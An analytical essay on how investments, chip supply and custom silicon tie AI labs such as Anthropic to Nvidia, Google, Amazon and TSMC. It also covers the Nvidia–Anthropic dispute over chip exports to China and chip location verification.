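TSMC was the most open about its reasons for investing. On 10 November its board approved investments of up to $500 million each in Anthropic and OpenAI (Chen, 2026, *TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI*). The OpenAI investment is in preferred stock, which usually has priority over ordinary shares if a company is sold or fails. According to Parekh, Kevin Zhang, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, called the investments part of a "reinforcing loop" that would make the industry healthier and, he hoped,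 larger.

This was a departure for TSMC, which had previously invested mostly in chip designers that might become customers. Newtalk's *台積電壓線入股Anthropic和OpenAI 同步成立投資子公司* (2026) quotes an analyst at Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute who thinks that TSMC, Nvidia and the cloud companies all need the two labs to succeed. He says the labs must raise enough money for at least two years of operations, so that they can finish their data centres and pay for computing before they earn steady profits. TSMC would do best if the labs then stayed ahead of Chinese competitors, because the cloud companies would keep buying processors and the chip designers would keep ordering them from TSMC. Another industry specialist suggests that the shares will give TSMC a better view of demand from the final users of its chips.

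Parekh points out that the investments are small for TSMC, which on the same day approved $40.9 billion of spending on factories, equipment and research. TSMC can afford to lose $1 billion, but a long fall in orders would do it much more harm.

Critics call such investments circular financing because the supplier's money can come back to it as sales. Suppose a chip designer buys $10 billion of shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the designer's processors. If the processors cost $2.5 billion to make, the designer reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit, although its cash has fallen by $2.5 billion. If the lab prospers, the designer has exchanged chips that cost $2.5 billion to make for valuable shares. If the lab fails, the designer has to write off the shares, and the $7.5 billion profit turns out to have come from its own money. Until the lab succeeds or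 fails, the sales figures are the same in both cases.

Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Estrada (2026), in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO*, that Nvidia's support for AI start-ups that buy its chips makes it harder to judge how much demand there would be without that support. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, reportedly raised concerns inside the company in the spring about how Nvidia chose the borrowers whose loans it backed and how it valued its guarantees. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating Nvidia's accounting, but the precise focus is unclear and an investigation does not show wrongdoing.

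Kress, who was also standing in as chief executive, told investors on 17 November that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective in our support". Huang returned to the job six days later. Kress's promise covers future deals and does not show how much of Nvidia's past demand depended on its support.

The Anthropic sale is a better answer to the critics, at least for one lab. The seven suppliers contributed $26 billion of the roughly $119.5 billion raised, or 22%, and public investors provided the rest. Institutional investors had reportedly ordered about $400 billion of shares before Anthropic set the price, so it could almost certainly have sold its shares without the suppliers. Those investors may also have been too optimistic about AI, but their money did not come from selling chips to Anthropic.

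Broadcom's case is less reassuring. Its $1 billion of shares is small compared with the roughly $125.2 billion in rent that Anthropic owes it over five years. But Broadcom has also promised to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which would cover about a third of that rent. If Anthropic used the whole amount, Broadcom would be lending its customer far more than it invested in the shares. Counting only shareholdings can therefore miss most of the money at risk in circular financing.

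### A stake compared with a lost order

A supplier's stake gives it a reason to care about the lab's value, and its sales give it a reason to care about the lab's orders. Suppose a safety measure changes the lab's value by V and reduces the supplier's sales by O. If the supplier owns a fraction q of the lab and makes a gross margin of m on its sales, its total gain or loss is

qV − mO.

Gross margin is the part of a sale left after the cost of making the product. NVIDIA reported a margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026. A cancelled order worth $1 billion would therefore cost it about $0.75 billion. Its 0.91% stake would lose about $0.9 billion if Anthropic's value fell by $100 billion, so the cancelled order hurts as much as a fall of about $82 billion:

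0.748 ÷ 0.0091 ≈ 82.

Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At that margin, the same cancelled order would match a fall of $78 billion to $79 billion. Nvidia paid $10 billion for its whole stake in Anthropic and earns that much gross profit in less than 11 days. The stake is therefore too small to have much effect on what Nvidia wants from the lab.

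The result is very different for Google and Amazon. If each made a 50% margin on the computing it supplies (a figure chosen only for illustration), losing a $1 billion order would cost it $0.5 billion. Google's stake would lose the same amount if Anthropic's value fell by $3.7 billion, and Amazon's would if it fell by $3.4 billion. Both companies therefore share substantially in Anthropic's fortunes through ownership alone. For TSMC, at the other extreme, losing one $1 billion order at the same margin would cost as much as losing its entire investment.

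During a shortage, Nvidia could probably sell the cancelled chips to someone else unless other labs were also cutting back, so its stake would matter relatively more. Nvidia would also have to consider its OpenAI shares and its guarantees. Parekh puts the guarantees at $530 billion in total, more than 50 times what Nvidia paid for its Anthropic shares. If that figure is right, Nvidia's strongest financial tie to the AI industry's success, apart from its sales, is the risk of having to pay on those guarantees.

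### When a stake rewards caution

A larger stake does not necessarily make a supplier more cautious. A delay that reduces a lab's chip orders may also reduce the lab's value, in which case the supplier would lose as both a seller and an owner. A supplier that owns part of a lab usually benefits from whatever makes the lab grow.

Suppliers that own shares in a lab benefit from caution when it prevents an accident that would destroy much of the lab's value. Suppose a test reduces the chance of an accident that would make Anthropic's shares worthless by one percentage point. The test is worth 1% of each owner's holding, which is about $1.5 billion to Google and $1.6 billion to Amazon, not counting Amazon's unconverted notes. It is worth only $100 million to Nvidia, and losing $134 million in orders because of the test would cancel that benefit. Nvidia would have a further reason to support the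 test if the accident would also end its future sales to Anthropic.

Ownership is a much weaker safeguard for everyone else. A shareholder can lose no more than the value of its shares, however much damage the company causes. If an accident cost the public $10 trillion, Nvidia's loss on its Anthropic shares would still be about $10 billion. Even if the law made the lab pay for all the harm, its owners' financial incentive to prevent that harm would be limited by the value of their shares.

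Investors may not have expected Anthropic to give up much growth for safety. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thought that the company's October filing played down the danger of AI and how much Anthropic would give up to reduce that danger. If he is right, some suppliers may have bought shares in a more cautious company than the filing described. They would have little power to make it less cautious, because their shares have no general vote.

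Investors with stakes in more than one lab could, in principle, weaken the race between them. Nvidia owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI for years, now has a small stake in Anthropic. An investor with equal stakes in two rivals gains nothing when a customer moves from one to the other, but it may lose on both if a rushed release damages confidence in the whole industry. In 2018 José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found that US airfares were 3% to 7% higher because the same investment funds owned shares in competing airlines, though other economists dispute the result. If shared ownership weakens competition between labs in the same way, they might have more time for testing.

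Nvidia is a poor candidate for that role because it also sells chips to both sides, and labs that are racing buy more of them. Google's stake in Anthropic is large enough for it to notice Anthropic's losses, but it owns all of Google DeepMind. If Gemini took $100 million of profit from Claude, Google would gain the full $100 million and lose only about $13 million through its Anthropic shares.

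## Labs and cloud companies that design their own chips

A company can acquire a missing skill far more easily than a symbiont can regain a lost gene. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic have all moved into chip design, partly to rely less on Nvidia. Google is the furthest along, but it still has to buy a great deal from other firms.

### What Google still buys

Google began using its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), in 2015. It designs the chips, rents them out through Google Cloud and uses them to train and run its Gemini models, so one company controls three layers of the supply chain. DIGITIMES's *TPU成雲端AI晶片市場二把手 聯發科拚上位ASIC獨家供應商* (2026) calls the TPU the strongest competitor to Nvidia's processors and cites industry sources who say TPU orders reliably make Google one of suppliers' three largest customers.

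Google's engineers decide how a TPU should work. A partner then does much of the work of turning the design into a layout that a factory can print, and supplies the circuits that pass data between chips. Broadcom did this for most of the TPU's history, but Google now makes several companies compete for the work. Broadcom has publicly acknowledged it will not get all the TPU orders, and MediaTek and Marvell are competing for the rest, according to DIGITIMES's *Google TPU訂單大搬風 聯發科、Marvell、博通三分天下* (2026). Google was still adding partners in August (Liu, 2026, *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*).

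Google designs its own processors but depends on much the same suppliers as Nvidia to produce them. TSMC manufactures the processors, and the high-bandwidth memory beside them has to come from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron. Google is also looking for alternatives to TSMC. *Google's TPU diversification challenges MediaTek and other ASIC partners* (Liu, 2026) cites reports that Google will use Intel's packaging for its next TPU and plans to have Samsung make some of the wafers.

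Designing its own chips appears to pay off for Google. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said that Google recovers the cost of its AI servers in less than two years overall, and in half that time when the servers use its own chips, called TPUs (Liu, 2026, *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*). Kurian has a reason to promote TPUs because Google sells them, and the figure depends on which costs he counts, but even a much smaller advantage would justify a large design team.

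### Selling chips to a rival

Google also supplies TPUs to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini. In April Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) took Broadcom's September earnings call to mean that Anthropic would need 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028.

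Some simple arithmetic suggests why Google might arm a competitor. Suppose an order would earn Google a profit of 5, and that Anthropic would use the chips to take 12 of profit away from Gemini. Google seems to lose by selling. But if Anthropic could replace three-quarters of those chips from other suppliers, it would still take 9 from Gemini after a refusal. Refusing would then save Google only 3 and cost it 5. In general, selling pays when

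m > (1 − r)d,

where m is the profit on the sale, d is the damage the rival could do with the chips, and r is the fraction of them that the rival could replace. A shortage lowers r. If Anthropic could replace only half the chips, refusing would save Gemini 6, and Google would do better to keep them.

Google has other reasons to sell TPUs. Larger orders spread the cost of designing each TPU generation over more chips and make Google a more important customer to TSMC and the memory makers. Google also owns a stake in Anthropic, so it benefits from any profit Anthropic makes using TPUs.

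### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015, which now designs Trainium, a processor for training and running AI models. On 1 December 2026 Amazon introduced a limited preview of Trainium3SR, which pairs the current chip, Trainium3, with a second one that speeds up the model's answers. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) explains that a model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. It then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its speed depends mainly on how quickly it can fetch data from memory. Trainium3 processes the prompt, and the new chip generates the answer using fast memory built into the chip itself. Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair.

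This design also changes what Amazon needs from its suppliers. A foundry makes the built-in memory as part of the chip, so a company that uses more built-in memory may need less from memory makers and more from the foundry.

The next generation, Trainium4, is due in the second half of 2027. Amazon expects it to have ten times the computing performance of Trainium3 but only twice the memory capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). Amazon also plans to sell Trainium chips directly to customers from late 2027, instead of only renting them out (TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026)).

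The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* describes Amazon as a laggard in both chips and models, while Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, see "impressive momentum" in its chip programme. Both can be right, since Amazon started well behind Google. Amazon also remains tied to Nvidia. When it announced Trainium4 in December 2025, it said the chip would support Nvidia's technology for connecting processors.

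### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own chips

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is for inference (running models after training). OpenAI unveiled it with Broadcom in June 2026. OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed expertise in areas such as connectivity, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI said that going from design to production took nine months, with help from its own models. If that help was substantial, a lab's own models can make it easier for the lab to learn to design chips as its suppliers do.

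OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems by the end of 2026 and more in 2027. A second version was well advanced and a third was in early planning. Jalapeño is not designed for training, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others for that work (Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026)). OpenAI will also supply chips to one of its own cloud providers, Microsoft, which is expected to buy 40% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*.

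Anthropic's effort is at a much earlier stage. In early July it was reportedly talking to Samsung about manufacturing a chip but had not committed to a design (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*). Two weeks later, *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Samsung had won the order and would use its 2-nanometre process, one of the most advanced in the industry. In August Anthropic confirmed that it was looking into a chip of its own. *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) describes it as an inference chip that Anthropic is designing with a partner. The reported aim is to make Claude cheaper to run rather than to match the fastest processors (Liu, 2026, *Anthropic's reported chip plans with Samsung could ease inference costs*). As of early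 December, Anthropic does not appear to have announced a finished design or a launch date.

### Running one model on several kinds of chip

Anthropic already limits its dependence on any one chip company by training and running Claude on Nvidia's processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. It says this lets it match each job to the most suitable chip and makes its service more resilient. Forkast reports that it has since added AMD processors, Microsoft's cloud, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis and a $10 billion, six-year agreement with Volta Infra, a company then seven months old, which will run Nvidia chips on hydroelectric power in Norway. Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, compares this way of buying to a hedging strategy.

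Moving a model to another kind of chip, called porting, takes skilled work. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are easy to copy, but the software that does arithmetic with them is harder to move. Engineers have to rewrite and tune the programs that multiply large blocks of numbers. They also have to divide the model among chips that have different amounts of memory and check that its answers are equally good. They have to repeat part of this work when the model or the chip changes.

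Errors can be hard to find. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse over several weeks. One involved the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for TPUs, and could make Claude overlook the most likely next word. Anthropic's usual tests missed the problem, and the differences between its hardware platforms made the faults harder to diagnose.

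Anthropic has not published what porting costs, but its computing bill suggests why it is willing to pay. The bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A 1% saving would be worth $89 million, enough to employ about 180 engineers for those six months at $1 million a year each. A lab with a $50 million bill would save only $500,000, enough for one engineer. Using several kinds of chip therefore makes much more sense for the largest labs.

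Anthropic should also get better terms from suppliers because it can threaten to move work elsewhere. *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power* (Liang, 2026) draws this conclusion about Nvidia. The threat is most effective before Anthropic signs a contract. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made minimum commitments to three cloud companies: Google is to receive $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. It owes the money as the companies deliver the capacity, whether or not it uses it. Anthropic can give new orders to whichever supplier makes the best offer, but it can't save much by abandoning capacity it has already agreed to buy. Its own customers, however, can leave at any time, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points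 out.

### Depending on a layer and depending on a partner

A lab can't train or run large models without AI chips, but it can often manage without a particular company's chips. Biologists measure how much an organism depends on a symbiont by removing the symbiont and measuring the loss, and the same approach works for labs. Suppose a lab gets 40% of its computing from Google's chips, 35% from Amazon's and 25% from Nvidia's. If Google cut it off and the other two could add capacity equal to 15% of the original total, the lab would lose 25% of its computing. If all three cut it off, it would lose everything. Its dependence is therefore 25% on Google and 100% on AI chips as a whole.

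During a shortage, the other suppliers might have no extra capacity, in which case the lab would lose the full 40% if Google left. To protect against that, a lab has to reserve spare capacity in advance and pay for it even if it never needs it.

Having several chip suppliers gives less protection if they all use the same factory. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If all three rely on one foundry that has a 2% chance of stopping production that year, the chance of losing all three is at least 1 in 50, which is 160 times as high.

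TSMC makes the main processors of Nvidia, Google and Amazon. It also makes OpenAI's Jalapeño chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Designing the chip makes OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia but more directly dependent on TSMC, because OpenAI and Broadcom have to secure factory space for it themselves instead of relying on Nvidia. Anthropic's plan to have Samsung make its chip would spread its risk further. But Samsung and TSMC both need ASML's lithography machines, and neither can replace ASML as a supplier.

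Contracts can also tie a lab to one layer of the supply chain for longer than to another. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, while its chip leases run for five. When a chip lease ends, Anthropic could replace the processors at that site with another company's, but it would still have 15 years of electricity to pay for. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. That would reduce its dependence on landlords but make it harder to cut back if demand fell.

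### Integration and safety at Google

Integration could make it cheaper for a company to hold back a dangerous model. If Anthropic delayed a model, it would still owe rent on its reserved computing. Most of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers, so a long pause in training could leave a lot of expensive capacity without its intended use, though some could go to safety tests or existing customers. Google has more options. It can use spare TPUs for its search engine or rent them to other companies, and its advertising profits don't depend on the next Gemini model arriving on time. It can also protect a model's weights from theft at every stage from the chip to the data centre without negotiating with a separate cloud provider.

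But integration also gives Google more reasons to release a model quickly, because its search, office and phone products all use Gemini. It also leaves fewer outsiders in a position to object. DeepMind's leaders apparently saw integration as a risk to safety. After Google bought the lab in 2014, it spent years seeking a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the lab's leaders thought a single company should not control powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks.

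The three leading labs have made broadly similar written commitments. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each describes dangerous abilities to test for and the protections a model should have if it acquires them. All three also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

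Both kinds of company have made safety promises that depend on what competitors do. Google's 2025 framework said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. Anthropic's original policy promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, but Mowshowitz reads its 2026 share filing as saying that it will accept outside evaluators inside the company and will slow down only if the industry does so together. These commitments therefore seem to depend more on rivalry between the labs than on whether a lab owns its chips.

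The companies differ somewhat more in what they publish about safety. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which it denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for their safety practices and Google DeepMind a C.

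Those grades are a year old, and they depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a careful but secretive company could score badly. Three companies are also far too few to test whether integration affects the grades. Even if it had no effect, the one integrated firm would come last by chance a third of the time.

The companies differ in many other ways. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its legal purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". If Anthropic publishes more than Google, its founders' convictions may explain both the publishing and their decision to start a separate lab. As OpenAI and Anthropic take on more of their own chip design, comparing each lab before and after may eventually provide better evidence, although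 its models, competitors and legal obligations would also have changed.

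## Nvidia and Anthropic on chip exports to China

Anthropic runs part of its work on Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest in Anthropic. The two companies have disagreed sharply in public about whether Nvidia should be free to sell advanced chips to China. Anthropic defends US export controls partly on safety grounds, so the dispute can help show whether supply and investment ties lead one company to adopt another's view of a safety measure.

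### The quarrel of 2025

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export certain advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended limits to most of the world. It sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many chips the middle tier could buy.

Anthropic argued for tighter controls in two submissions to the government that spring. In March it asked the White House to restrict the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits on exports to China. In April it supported the Diffusion Rule and proposed changes. The rule let a buyer in a middle-tier country order about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold, because smugglers could split a large purchase into small ones. It also wanted more money for enforcement and larger allowances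 for countries with secure data centres.

Anthropic's April submission mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales" and said that America could not win in AI by manipulating regulators. Chinese customs officers had caught smugglers using both methods, but with ordinary processors and graphics cards. AI servers are too heavy to hide under a coat, and people who divert them rely on shell companies and false paperwork. Nvidia therefore had reason to question the examples, but not to dismiss smuggling in general. The Trump administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule in May, before it took effect.

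Anthropic also gave up some of its own sales. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies that were more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operated, which reportedly cost it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The case for controls and the case against

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for export controls in a January 2025 essay. Training methods spread quickly, but few firms can make advanced chips, and governments can count and license the chips. Amodei expected that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips to build and might arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems at first. He did not think more efficient training would change this, because labs put the savings into larger models.

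The safety argument for export controls is that if fewer developers can build a system capable of helping with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, fewer have to take precautions or agree on common rules. A lab that is well ahead can also take more time for testing. This assumes that the leaders would use their lead for caution rather than to move faster. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, since they hold back Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers.

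Huang has long argued that it is better to keep Chinese companies reliant on US technology, which also discourages them from developing their own (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). If Nvidia can't sell in China, its Chinese competitors gain customers that no subsidy could have given them. Chinese programmers, a large share of the world's AI researchers, then write software for those competitors' chips, which makes the chips easier to sell in other countries. Nvidia also loses revenue that would have paid for research. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) names Huawei and Cambricon among the likely winners.

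This view also has a safety argument. The US government can put pressure on Chinese labs as long as they need American chips, but it loses that power once they have a good substitute. However, China's government wants domestic chips whatever the US does. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20 even when US rules allowed the sale, so selling more chips may delay the substitutes less than Huang hopes.

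Much of the disagreement is about timing. Suppose controls keep 1 million chips a year out of China, and Chinese factories respond by making 200,000 more than they otherwise would in the first year, 400,000 more in the second, and so on. In the fifth year, the extra production equals the lost imports. By the end of the ninth, it has made up for all the chips lost since the start, and after that China has had more chips in total than it would have had without controls. On these numbers, someone who expects the most dangerous systems within three years should favour controls, while someone who cares most about who leads the industry in 15 years might not.

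Controls on chips are much less likely to backfire if controls on chipmaking machines hold. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China, and it requires licences for the better deep ultraviolet machines. Chinese foundries therefore have to print the finest patterns in several passes on older equipment, which takes longer and ruins more chips. If this halved the growth in the example to 100,000 chips a year, Chinese factories would need 19 years instead of nine to make up the total. Engineers in Shenzhen had reportedly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine by 2025, but it had not yet produced working chips.

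### Priority for US buyers and proof of location

The GAIN AI Act, a bill from 2025, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill that October. Microsoft supported it publicly, and Amazon and Anthropic reportedly did too. All three were trying to buy scarce processors, so they had a commercial reason to support it, apart from any concern about safety. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill would restrict competition around the world. Congress left the act out of the final defence bill in December.

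The Chip Security Act, a bill to address chip smuggling, would require makers of advanced AI chips to add a way to verify the chips' location before exporting them. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

The best-known method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, which proves that this particular chip is answering, and sends it back. The server measures how long the reply takes. The chip's distance from the server can be no more than

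v × (t − p) ÷ 2,

where v is the fastest speed at which the signal could travel, t is the time between question and answer, and p is the least time the chip needs to prepare its answer. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond through empty space and about 200 through ordinary optical fibre. If a server in Singapore sends a signal to a chip and receives a reply 5 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, even assuming the signal travelled at the higher speed and the chip replied instantly. China's southern coast is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, and someone holding the chip could only lengthen that time.

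A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may just be busy. The method therefore needs servers fairly close to where the chips are supposed to be. Using several servers narrows the area, and TechSpot cites former engineer Tim Fist as saying that the result would be accurate to the level of a country. This is harder near borders. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to receive an answer within about a millisecond to rule out a chip across the border.

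Timing a chip's responses can't show who is using it or for what. A chip in Malaysia passes the test even if a Chinese lab is renting it over the internet. A chip can also be moved after a check, and anyone who extracted its secret key could respond from Singapore while the chip ran in Shenzhen. If a chip stops responding, it may be stolen, broken or offline, and an inspector still has to find out which.

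The method has worked in demonstrations. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, point to prototypes on Nvidia's H100. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracked the AI chips in its own data centres for security. But Google controls those data centres and has no reason to evade its own tracking, while a tracking system for exports has to work even when the chip's owner is trying to defeat it.

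### Nvidia's objections and its own software

Nvidia's main worry was that foreign customers would stop trusting its products. In July 2025 the Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden security weaknesses. It answered in August that its chips had no backdoors or remote off switches, and that building them in would help hackers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that delay-based tracking needs neither feature, and the bill doesn't require them. But customers who fear American control of their computers may not care about the difference, so Nvidia could face a real commercial risk even if its technical objection is weak.

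Others doubted that the technology was ready. Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that it was not yet viable and would do more harm than good. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers seem to have been more confident. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who helped write the bill, says company representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on Foster's account.

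In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), it could indicate which country a chip was in, but Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. It estimates location from data that servers report about themselves and from communication delays (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026)). Installation was optional at first, which made the software more useful to honest owners than for stopping smugglers.

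The bill has become more flexible in Congress. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among about four methods, including timing signals and periodic inspections, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that owners could move chips before inspectors arrived if inspections came at predictable times. She also notes that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, whereas Foster's original plan gave it six months to write the rules. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* analyses a draft that left out consumer hardware and did not require a remote off switch.

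### The investment and the statements that followed

On 18 November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which in turn planned to use up to a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. The announcement set no terms on export policy.

Neither company softened its position in the following months. On 3 December Huang said the GAIN AI Act would harm the United States even more than the Diffusion Rule. Five days later President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved customers in China if 25% of the proceeds went to the US government.

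In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply requirements, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders, and could ship at most half as much computing power to China as to US customers. The rule gave American buyers some of the priority they would have had under the GAIN AI Act, but allowed sales that Anthropic wanted to stop.

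On 20 January, two months after the investment agreement, Amodei attacked the decision at the World Economic Forum in Davos and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In an essay later that month, he called for democracies to deny China chips and the machines that make them. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers, and said this strengthened the case for chip controls.

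### Huang's resignation and Nvidia's change of tone

Nvidia and Anthropic have publicly disagreed about chip exports to China. In April 2025, Anthropic called for tighter US export controls and said that smugglers had hidden chips in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales" and said that American firms should focus on innovation. The companies became business partners that November, when Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, continued to oppose the sale of advanced chips to China, and in January 2026 he compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

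The affair mattered for export policy because Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips, faced questions about whether some had gone to China. Huang has testified that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Trump had publicly called for this and took credit for it, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). He also said that Nvidia should continue investigating whether it had complied with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

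The law had tightened while Huang was away. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted processors in other countries when they could not buy them. A Commerce Department rule of 19 November treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, so Chinese companies now need a licence to rent large blocks of them abroad. Cloud providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The rule particularly affects Malaysia, Singapore and other parts of Southeast Asia.

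Nvidia had also stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. It sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that ended in October, about 2% of its revenue, but its forecast for later sales included none (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). It therefore had less to lose from accepting controls than it had a year earlier.

On 30 November, the day before Huang's first closed hearing in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI processors to use Fleet Intelligence. It also said it would apply the remote-access rule worldwide and that it supported a law to give the rule a firmer legal basis. It said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips companies may send to countries of concern, and how many.

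These concessions are real but limited. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-centre processors. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. That would be around a million processors, assuming each draws about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling and networking. The new requirement also leaves out many other kinds of customer.

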